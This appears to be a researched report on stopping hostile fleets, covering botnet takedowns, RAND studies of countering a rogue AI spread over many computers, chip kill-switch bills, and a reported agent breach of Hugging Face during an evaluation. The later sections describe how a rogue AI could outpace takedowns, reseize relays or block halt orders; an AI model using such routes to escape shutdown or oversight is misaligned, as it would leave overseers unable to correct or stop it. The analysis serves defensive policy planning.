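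The two armies have therefore turned to drones that do not need a radio link. In 2024 they began to use large numbers of drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable as they fly. The cable carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back, so jammers cannot block the link and outsiders cannot send the drone false orders by radio. However, the cable adds weight, limits the drone's range to the cable's length and can snag or break.

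Onboard guidance is the other approach. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and the drone's computer follows it with the camera for the last part of the flight, even if the link fails. Some drones can also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, so they depend less on satellites. Both armies have reasons to exaggerate or conceal how well this works, so published success rates may be unreliable.

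These drones are designed to carry on when they lose their link, unlike a robotaxi that halts when it loses remote support. A civilian drone that loses its link usually hovers, lands or flies home, so a defender can interrupt its mission by jamming it. A weapon that did the same would be useless on a jammed battlefield.

Jamming would not stop a rogue fleet of such drones, and a broadcast halt order would not reach a drone without a working radio. Someone could cut the cables of fibre-optic drones one at a time, but a drone with onboard guidance may still finish its attack. Otherwise, only limits set before take-off, such as a maximum flight time or a boundary, could stop these drones without physical force. A boundary works only while the drone knows where it is, and whoever launches the drones can leave out both limits.

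## Botnets shut down through their own command channels

Unlike a drone with onboard guidance, which can finish its attack without receiving further orders, a computer in a botnet is useless to its controller without them. It therefore keeps asking for orders, and police who take over the command channel can reply. Since 2011, authorities have sent stop or removal orders this way to several botnets of hundreds of thousands of computers, which has given them more practice with botnets than with any other kind of hostile fleet.

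### Central and peer-to-peer control

In a centrally controlled botnet, the malicious software (malware) on each computer contains the addresses of one or more servers. The computer regularly contacts a server to collect any waiting orders, opening the connection itself, as a robot vacuum does. Specialists call this contact a beacon. Whoever controls the servers, including police who have seized them, can give orders to the whole botnet.

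A peer-to-peer botnet has no central command server. Each infected computer keeps a list of several others, its peers, and exchanges orders and updated lists with them. The controller gives an order to a few computers and lets it spread. Seizing one computer achieves almost nothing, because the rest still have each other's addresses.

Either kind of botnet can also use signed orders. Police who seize a server without the private key can then block the controller's orders but can't send their own.

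### Coreflood: a stop order that lasted until the next restart

Coreflood stole banking details by recording what people typed, and had infected more than 2 million computers, according to the Department of Justice. On 12 April 2011 the US government seized five of its servers and took over its domain names. The government then ran two substitute servers, which answered each beacon from an infected computer in the United States with a command to stop the malware.

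Prosecutors filed a civil lawsuit against 13 unnamed operators, and a federal court in Connecticut gave permission through a temporary restraining order. The Register (2011) reported that no American law enforcement agency had asked a court for this before, though Dutch officials had done something similar to the Bredolab botnet in 2010. The method worked because Coreflood was old. Unlike many newer botnets, it did not authenticate such commands (Virus Bulletin, *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet*, 2011).

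The stop order left the malware on the disk, so it started again whenever the computer restarted, sent another beacon and received another stop order. If the substitute server had gone offline, the malware would have kept running after the next restart.

The Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that by 22 April daily beacons had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad. The servers sent no stop orders abroad, so those orders cannot explain most of the decline. The department attributes it to antivirus companies catching up with Coreflood once it could no longer update itself, and to owners disconnecting their computers after learning of the infection. Beacons are an imprecise measure, because a computer that restarts three times in a day may count three times. The last day of the count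 was Good Friday, when many office computers were presumably off.

The stop order did give owners time. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers, and could investigate and repair them without rushing to stop data theft.

Coreflood could also uninstall itself on command. *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011) told the court that the FBI had tested this successfully, but the agency used it only on computers whose owners had consented in writing. The FBI removed the malware from 19,000 computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*. By then the botnet had shrunk by more than 95%, and the FBI asked to switch off the substitute server. Some computers were still infected, but reaching them all would have required a court order allowing removal without the owners' consent, which the FBI did not request.

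### Emotet: new keys in an ordinary update

Emotet spread by email and installed other criminals' malware, including ransomware. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took control of its servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Police outside the United States replaced a file on one of the servers with their own, and infected computers downloaded it as a normal Emotet update. The file gave the malware new encryption keys and a new list of police-controlled servers, which recorded each computer's address and passed nothing on.

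The FBI's court papers suggest that the order reached few American computers in its first weeks. Newman (2021), in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, put the number of infected computers at about 1.6 million worldwide, with over 45,000 in the United States that still appeared to be infected. Between 26 January and 19 February, about 2,000 American computers received the file, roughly 4% of those 45,000. Emotet made contact about every 15 minutes, so a computer that stayed on throughout would have tried to connect more than 2,000 times. The computers that didn't receive the file may have been off, already clean, or unable to reach the server with the police file. The police also counted computers by internet address, and one computer can have several addresses over nine months, so the true share may have been much higher than 4%.

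In late April 2021, a module from Germany's federal police uninstalled Emotet. Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021) reports that it was removed "from all infected devices", but the module can only have worked on computers that had installed the police update. Emotet returned in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version on computers it had infected. The police had removed Emotet from the old computers, but somebody still had the program and partners willing to spread it.

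### Qakbot: the FBI changes the locks

Qakbot was in the same business as Emotet. According to an FBI affidavit published by the Department of Justice (2023), it had infected about 700,000 computers worldwide, including 200,000 in the United States. Its controllers had added a relay program to some of the infected computers. The others each had a list of 10 to 20 relays and contacted them every one to four minutes. The relays passed messages through a second layer of servers to the main server. The controllers rented all of these servers outside the United States.

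The FBI had gained access to the controllers' own computers and knew their encryption keys. In August 2023 it planned to take over the botnet in four steps:

1. Identify the current relays.
2. Order each relay to replace its relay program with an FBI version, whose new key would lock the controllers out.
3. Order the relays to connect to an FBI server instead of the controllers' servers.
4. Tell each infected computer that made contact to download an uninstaller.

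The order of the steps matters because, if the FBI had begun with the uninstaller, the controllers could have used their remaining relays to send out a new list of servers.

The Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* said the malware "is being deleted" but did not say from how many computers. The uninstaller left behind any other malware Qakbot had installed. Authorities also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, but the announcement mentions no arrests. In December 2023 Microsoft reported new emails carrying Qakbot. In 2025 American prosecutors charged the alleged leader of the group behind Qakbot and said he had continued to attack companies by other means.

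### PlugX: a botnet for seven dollars

One version of the spying software PlugX spreads through USB sticks and contacts a single internet address built into its code. The American government attributes this version to Mustang Panda, a hacking group that it says China paid. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the address for $7. The malware used no public-key cryptography, so it could not check whether Sekoia or its makers controlled the address. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, report that 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries contacted it within six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. They warn that someone else could take over a seemingly dead botnet just as cheaply.

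PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia also designed a more thorough method, which would run new code on the computer and clean any USB sticks plugged into it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, the campaign mostly used the built-in command because it was less intrusive. SecurityWeek points out that removal commands cannot reach isolated computers or unplugged USB sticks. An infected stick can therefore reinfect a cleaned computer.

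In the United States, the FBI and its French partners sent the command under nine successive warrants from August 2024 to 3 January 2025. The Department of Justice counted approximately 4,258 cleaned "computers and networks" in *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but this total, like Emotet's, may count the same computer several times.

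### One warrant for computers in many places

Prosecutors in the Coreflood case sued partly because an ordinary search warrant was poorly suited to a botnet. With few exceptions, an American magistrate judge could authorise a search only within their own district, and nobody knew exactly where the infected computers were. Since a change to the federal rules in December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) has allowed one judge to authorise a remote search of computers that hackers have damaged in five or more districts. The FBI relied on this rule for Emotet, Qakbot and PlugX. The Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) for a Search* records that the FBI also sought a warrant for infected routers in homes and small offices.

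A search warrant is an odd fit for deleting malware, because it allows officers to look for evidence and seize it. The PlugX warrant therefore treats deletion as part of the seizure. Each warrant also lasted only 14 days, so the FBI needed nine.

Court approval can be quick. In the Qakbot case, an FBI agent swore the affidavit by telephone. Learning how the botnet worked, obtaining the keys and testing the replacement programs took longer. For a fleet of robots, the authorities could do much of that work before an emergency.

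Companies, too, can still bring civil suits. In 2025 Google sued unknown people who sold access to infected devices. The Southern District of New York issued a restraining order on 30 May and later extended it (*Google LLC v. Does 1-25*, 2025). A robot maker whose machines had been hijacked could presumably ask a court for a similar order.

### Conficker: signed updates and 50,000 names a day

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. It installed only updates signed with its makers' private key, which the defenders did not have. They therefore could not send it a removal order, even from a server that every infected computer contacted.

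Defenders could keep infected computers from receiving updates from Conficker's makers. Each infected computer used the date to calculate a list of domain names and looked for an update at those names. The makers knew the list in advance and had to register only one name on it to deliver an update. Security researchers worked out the calculation, and a group of companies and internet bodies, later called the Conficker Working Group, began registering or blocking the names before the makers could use them.

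The first versions produced 250 names a day. In 2009 the makers released a version that produced 50,000, spread over more than 100 national and other domains, of which each computer tried 500. The defenders now needed the cooperation of registries around the world, and a single gap mattered. If the makers held one of the 50,000 names, a given computer had a 1% chance of trying it that day. With one gap each day for *n* days, the chance that the computer found an update at least once is:

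1 − 0.99ⁿ

A defence that blocked 49,999 names out of 50,000 every day would still lose 26% of the computers after 30 days and 63% after 100 days.

Conficker's makers also got around the blocked domain names by using the newer version's ability to pass updates directly between infected computers. They distributed an update this way in April 2009. Blocking the names limited what they could do with the botnet but did not remove the worm from infected computers, and many machines still had it years later.

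### Botnets without a centre

Peer-to-peer botnets have no central server like the one that made Coreflood easy to stop. Rossow and colleagues (2013), in *P2PWNED*, modelled such botnets as networks of computers and links, estimated the size of the eleven then active, and tested ways to disrupt them. Some of these botnets had more than a million members.

In the most common attack, the defenders' computers join the botnet as peers and send the infected computers false peer lists, in which every entry leads back to the defenders. An infected computer that has lost all its real peers this way can no longer receive the controller's orders. Rossow and colleagues found that Kelihos and ZeroAccess were vulnerable to this attack, while Sality and GameOver Zeus resisted it well. Sality gave priority to peers that had proved reliable over time, so newcomers were slow to displace them. GameOver Zeus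 accepted only a few peers from any one part of the internet, and if it lost contact with its peers, it fell back on a calculated list of domain names, like Conficker's.

The American authorities later disrupted Kelihos under the amended Rule 41. GameOver Zeus was harder to disrupt. It had infected hundreds of thousands of computers and stole from their owners' bank accounts, according to the Department of Justice, which again sued for a restraining order. Around the start of June 2014, authorities and security companies in several countries attacked all of its channels together. They filled the peer lists with false entries, seized servers that relayed its traffic and took over the backup domain names. An American court could not seize those in Russia's domain, so it ordered American internet providers to block them. The controllers could have used any channel left open to repair the others.

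This isolated the computers, but their owners still had to remove the malware. Within about six weeks, criminals were sending out a new version that no longer used peers.

More recent botnets combine several of these protections. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the servers and domains of four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf, which had infected more than three million devices such as cameras, routers and television boxes. Kimwolf had lost its domain names several times in December 2025. Researchers at the Chinese security company XLab found that its controllers then published their server's address through a naming service on the Ethereum blockchain, where no registry can delete it. Its devices also checked a signature before obeying an order. Police can still seize the server at that address, but the controllers can then publish a new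 address. Without the private key, police also cannot use the seized server to tell the devices to stop.

### Changing software on a stranger's computer

The owner of an infected computer has usually done nothing wrong and does not know about the infection. In 2011 the American government treated this as a reason for restraint when it took down the Coreflood botnet. Krebs on Security's *U.S. Government Takes Down Coreflood Botnet* (2011) reported that owners could opt out of the stop order if they wanted to keep Coreflood running. The government also needed their signature to remove it. By 2021 officials were changing the malware on people's computers without asking, and by 2023 they were removing it.

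The small number of computers cleaned with consent explains the change. The FBI cleaned 19,000 this way, about 1% of the 2 million that Coreflood had infected over the years. Few owners were likely to answer a letter about a program they had never heard of.

Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023) objected to the breadth of the Qakbot warrant, because its wording seemed to let the FBI enter every computer it could reach and find out afterwards which ones were infected. But according to the affidavit, only a computer with the malware has the list of relays and the keys to communicate with them, so an uninfected computer would never contact the FBI's server for orders. This reasoning is weaker for PlugX, because the FBI said only that "many or all" of the contacts it counted came from infected computers. However, a command to PlugX does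 nothing on a computer without PlugX.

The agencies also told the courts that their programs would not read or copy the owners' files. The FBI set this limit itself, and owners have no easy way to check that it was followed. The FBI could have used its access to the command channel to make the malware install almost anything.

When to notify owners is also disputed. The FBI asked to tell owners about the Qakbot search only after it was over, up to 30 days later, because an earlier warning would also reach the controllers. For PlugX, it promised notices through internet providers and on its website. Delaying notice could harm owners, because the removal orders left other malware in place. An owner who heard nothing for a month might keep typing passwords that someone else was stealing.

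### When the order itself does damage

Officials did not at first order Coreflood to remove itself from infected computers because they feared the command might crash some of them, according to a security researcher in Dark Reading's *Coreflood Botnet An Attractive Target For Takedown For Many Reasons*. About twenty hospitals and health-care companies had infected computers, so a crash could have hurt people.

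In later cases, the FBI responded by testing. It told the court that it had extensively tested the Qakbot programs and examined their source code, and that the PlugX command affected no legitimate files. Tests help, but nobody can try a command on every combination of hardware and software. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, had passed the company's own check. A command that crashed only one computer in a thousand would crash 700 of Qakbot's 700,000.

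A milder order reduces the risk further but is less thorough. The Coreflood stop order was easy to undo but had to be repeated after every restart. PlugX's own delete command was simpler than Sekoia's alternative but left the USB sticks infected. Officials could also have sent their orders in stages, starting with a few hundred computers.

### Orders that cross borders

A botnet's computers are in many countries, and no court has authority over all of them. The Coreflood servers did not respond to foreign computers, and the FBI passed those computers' addresses to police abroad.

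The police had put the Emotet file on a server that all the infected computers might use, so it went to infected computers everywhere. An American judge had to consider it only because some of those computers were in the United States. The FBI argued that foreign officers had replaced the file, and said it was requesting a warrant "out of an abundance of caution" in case a court saw the operation as a joint venture.

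The American warrant for the Qakbot operation covered only computers in the United States, but the FBI's server also sent the uninstaller to computers "elsewhere". Six other countries took part. The announcement gives no legal basis for changing computers in the rest of the world, though few governments were likely to object to having the malware removed.

Sekoia let each country decide whether to remove PlugX. It built a website where national authorities could see the infected addresses in their networks and choose which to clean. Thirty-four countries asked for the data, 22 showed interest in removal, and ten carried it out, under the supervision of French prosecutors and police. They sent 59,475 removal orders to 5,539 addresses, or about 11 to each, perhaps because many computers shared an address or were reinfected. This approach respected every country's authority, but it did not remove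 the malware in most of the 170 countries where it had turned up. A stop order for a fleet of robots sold around the world could also take effect in only some countries if each had to approve it.

### What a hijacked robot would do differently

Most botnets don't adapt by themselves during a takedown. Coreflood's program followed the server's commands, so a person had to notice the takedown and work out a response. This reliance on people helped the FBI against Qakbot, because an infected computer that was switched on would check in within about four minutes, perhaps before any of the botnet's operators had noticed a problem.

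An AI directing a fleet might react much faster than human controllers. Suppose a fleet takes its orders through 15 relays, and the police take over one relay a minute. An AI that notices after two minutes can still use the other 13 to send the machines a new list of servers and new keys. The police would have to take over all 15 at nearly the same time, or first cut the AI off from the relays. Defenders already needed this kind of coordination against human controllers in the GameOver Zeus operation.

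A shutdown order also affects a robot differently from a computer. When the FBI removes Qakbot, the computer goes on working for its owner. Deleting a hijacker's software from a robot may leave nothing to steer it, so the robot needs a safe way to stop first. Cutting off the hijacker's access may not be enough either. It keeps a computer from receiving new malware, but a robot could keep carrying out its last order.

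Defenders also have less time to stop a rogue fleet of vehicles than a botnet. The PlugX operation cleaned American computers over more than four months, whenever they made contact. A stolen password can do harm in that time, but a vehicle that someone is driving into crowds has to be stopped within seconds.

In other respects, a fleet's rightful operator is better placed than the FBI was. The operator knows how many machines there are, can test a stop order on identical ones, and doesn't have to break into a criminal's computer to learn how the command channel works. It can also get consent in advance by writing the right to halt a hijacked machine into the sale or lease contract.

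## Proposals for stopping a rogue AI spread over many machines

Police stopped most of the botnets by taking over or blocking the channel that carried their orders. An AI that copies itself from computer to computer may have no such channel, because each copy can decide for itself what to do. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research institute RAND, examines three ways a government might fight one: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI.

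In Vermeer's extreme scenario, the AI has spread around the world or is about to, can affect physical equipment as well as computers, and can survive without people to maintain it. Officials have concluded that it is an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity and to the US government. Vermeer chose options that might work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, although he thinks they would probably be a critical part of any strategy.

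### Nuclear explosions in space

One proposal is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth. This produces an electromagnetic pulse, which sends a surge of voltage through wires and electronics on the ground. The aim would be to destroy the computers the AI runs on, or the power and communications they need. The United States could do this with its own arsenal, on the president's order.

Nobody can find out how much damage the pulse would do without setting one off. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be among the better protected buildings. The strongest part of each pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land (15 million square kilometres) would therefore take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

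The plan would make sense only if four things were true: the pulse does enough damage, the United States has enough suitable weapons, the pulse harms the AI more than the people fighting it, and other nuclear powers do not launch their own weapons. Even if each had a 50% chance, independently of the others, the chance of all four being true would be only about 6%.

The third condition is particularly doubtful. The pulse could wreck power grids, and hospitals, water works and telephone networks would then fail in countries that had no say in the decision. The AI might meanwhile recover from backups. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, and points out that if officials know which computers to target, they can cut the power there instead.

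### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would stop the AI from making more copies of itself and prevent the existing copies from working together. No single authority can order a shutdown. Vermeer examines three ways to bring one about.

The first option uses routing, the process by which networks tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the American government would have to control almost all of these companies at the same time, and most of them are probably outside the United States.

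The domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, is a more practical target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If they shut the servers down, most lookups would keep working for about a day, because other servers hold copies of the root data. A capable AI could also do without the names that people rely on and use the numerical addresses directly.

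The third way is to disconnect the cables. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Thousands of people would have to work at hundreds of sites, and private links and satellites would still carry some traffic. Vermeer considers this technically infeasible with today's internet.

Any successful shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and factories everywhere, and it would only contain the AI. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet. Vermeer thinks the first two methods might work for a time but doubts they would stop an AI clever enough to find its own routes.

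### AI sent against AI

Vermeer also considers two kinds of AI tool, neither of which exists yet. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power so that the rogue AI had less. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for and delete copies of the rogue AI. Whoever built such a tool could release it whether or not other governments agreed.

Both tools would have to break into other people's computers. That goes further than the botnet removal orders, which used a connection the malware had opened. The vermin would also slow down every computer they reached, including those in hospitals. Ideally the vermin would have an off switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it to shut them down.

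If the hunter's makers restrict it tightly, it may be too weak to beat an unrestricted rogue AI, but if they don't, it could become a second rogue AI. Its one advantage would be that its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from hijacked machines. Vermeer considers AI tools the most promising of the three options but calls them highly speculative.

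He suggests using the AI tools first, then the internet shutdown, and the pulse as a last resort. This order makes sense because the tools need the internet to spread. He warns that the combination might still fail, and puts more weight on prevention and on plans that governments agree on before a crisis.

### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might respond to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025, with different participants each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All the members of one group were officials, while another group had only one official. The participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security, in two-hour sessions that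 required no preparation.

In the first turn, the participants learned that a huge cyberattack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread through systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

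Attribution dominated the discussion because the right response depended on who was responsible. If China had attacked, participants saw an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need to cooperate closely with China within days to lock down networks. It could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

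The design of the exercise probably contributed to this result, because the organisers withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn and asked the participants about attribution. The participants might have listed different priorities if the scenario had named the culprit at once and asked how to stop the vehicles.

Participants also looked for measures that would be right whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. An operator doesn't need to know a hijacker's nationality to halt a hijacked fleet, although it helps to know which keys and servers the hijacker controls.

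All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. The groups did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. The government would need to work with the companies, many of them foreign, that make and run the machines. Some participants suggested that each machine would need a physical shutdown switch, since an attacker might control its software. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights. In the groups that discussed the public's role, some people wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

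An exercise like this can show, before a crisis, what experienced people would ask for and what their plans lack, such as a list of the machines they want to switch off. It does not show how likely such an attack is, because the organisers wrote the attack into the scenario, or whether any of the measures would work, because nobody had to carry them out. RAND plans further runs in which participants will have some of the capabilities they asked for, which would at least show whether these change their decisions.

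### A switch in the chip

Large AI models run on specialised chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. A government that could disable those chips remotely might stop an AI in any data centre it had copied itself to. The chips could be built to obey a signed halt order, but an AI might block the order. They could instead run only while they received a regular permission signal, though a faulty transmitter would pose the same risk as it does for robots.

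The debate in Congress about such mechanisms began with smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but an estimated 140,000 were smuggled there in 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. The original text of the bill, Rep. Huizenga's office's *Chip Security Act* (2025), provided for location checks on exported chips and required officials to assess what else to add. That could have included a kill switch or a way to slow the chip down, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The security case for a switch is that it makes a stolen chip useless to the thief, when a location check can only report the theft. A switch would also give the authorities a way to stop a dangerous AI if the owner of the data centre refused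 to help.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects that kill switches create "single points of failure". The company compares them to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip that others could have exploited. NVIDIA also rejects the comparison with a phone that its owner can erase remotely, because the owner chooses to use that function and controls it.

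The KA-SAT attack supports this objection, and a switch in every AI chip would be a far more valuable target than those modems. A rogue AI that got hold of the keys could disable the chips its opponents were using to fight it.

The Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that checking a chip's location is different from controlling it. Software on the chip would respond to a signal from a trusted server, and the travel time would show the chip's location to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). The chip would work normally wherever it was. This reply works for location checks, but it does not answer the objection to a kill switch, and the Action Fund says it does not want kill switches either.

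A supporter of a kill switch for chips could answer Nvidia's objection by proposing that several bodies share control of it, as with the halt key proposed for vehicles, and that the order could only pause a chip, not destroy it. A programming error in the switch could still let an intruder bypass the keys, and chip owners abroad might not trust any group of bodies the US government chose.

There was also a dispute about whether location checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*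 (2026). The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia then announced, at the end of November, that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's tracking technology. This announcement makes it hard to keep calling location checks infeasible, although an AI or a smuggler might still find ways to fake a chip's location.

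### The bills before Congress in late 2026

The Chip Security Act came close to becoming law in early December 2026, when the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century. As of November, the Trump administration had not endorsed the three bills, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

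The act would do little to stop a rogue AI directly. It would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area. This provision does not forbid companies to build a switch, and it leaves the department's other export powers unchanged, so it is narrower than the ban the Action Fund describes. The June version also exempts chips inside the United States and chips not meant for AI data centres. In a crisis, the act's main benefit would be a record of where many of the exported chips were, which would help officials decide whose power to cut.

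A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, targets companies instead of chips. It would require them to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It would apply to systems trained with over $100 million of computing. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 26 November, though Lieu, one of its two sponsors, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

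According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. OpenAI was running the evaluation, so it could presumably stop the agent without disabling anyone else's chips.

Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. But the bill excludes systems that a company does not offer to others and incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the breach. A shutdown order is most useful when a company still controls its machines and is slow or unwilling to stop them. If an AI has copied itself to strangers' computers, the copies will keep running even if the company obeys the order.

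### AI on computers and AI in control of machines

Stopping an AI that has spread over computers is a different task from stopping one that directs robots or vehicles, because software can copy itself. Suppose a rogue AI is running on 10,000 computers and defenders remove it from 99% of them. If the remaining 100 copies double in number every day, there are more than 10,000 again after a week. If defenders cut the power to 99% of a rogue fleet of 10,000 robots, 100 robots are still dangerous, but there are no more than 100 a week later unless the AI hijacks or builds others. (The agents in RAND's exercise had begun to seize factories, which would remove this advantage.)

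The electromagnetic pulse is even less suitable against robots than against data centres. Long cables pick up more of the pulse than short ones, so a robot away from its charger may survive while the power grid fails. Vermeer mentions that shielded robots might be largely unaffected. Any surviving robots would eventually run out of charge, but people would lose electricity immediately.

An internet shutdown would halt only the machines designed to stop when they lose their connection, and the operator's stop order might no longer reach the others. Cutting the connection is more useful when an AI in a distant data centre steers the machines directly. Even then, blocking the fleet's own network would cut it with far less harm than shutting down the internet.

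A hunter AI could in principle delete the rogue software from a robot, provided the altered firmware allowed access and the robot could still stop safely. Robots would also need a safe way to stop if the authorities shut down a data-centre model that a whole fleet relies on, because every machine would lose its guidance at once. Such a shutdown would not affect robots that carry their own models. The Chip Security Act would not cover these robots' chips, which are generally not made for data centres, and a small onboard model may cost far less to train than the $100 million that brings a system under the AI Kill Switch Act.

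The local measures that Vermeer set aside apply best to machine fleets. An operator can cut the power at a fleet's charging depots, isolate its servers or block its mobile connections without affecting the rest of the world. The targeted shutdown that RAND's participants asked for also suits physical machines, which have known makers and usually known owners. Officials could list the largest fleets and the people able to halt them, and test with each company whether a stop order gets through. Such a list would be much harder to compile for an AI that could be on any computer in the world.
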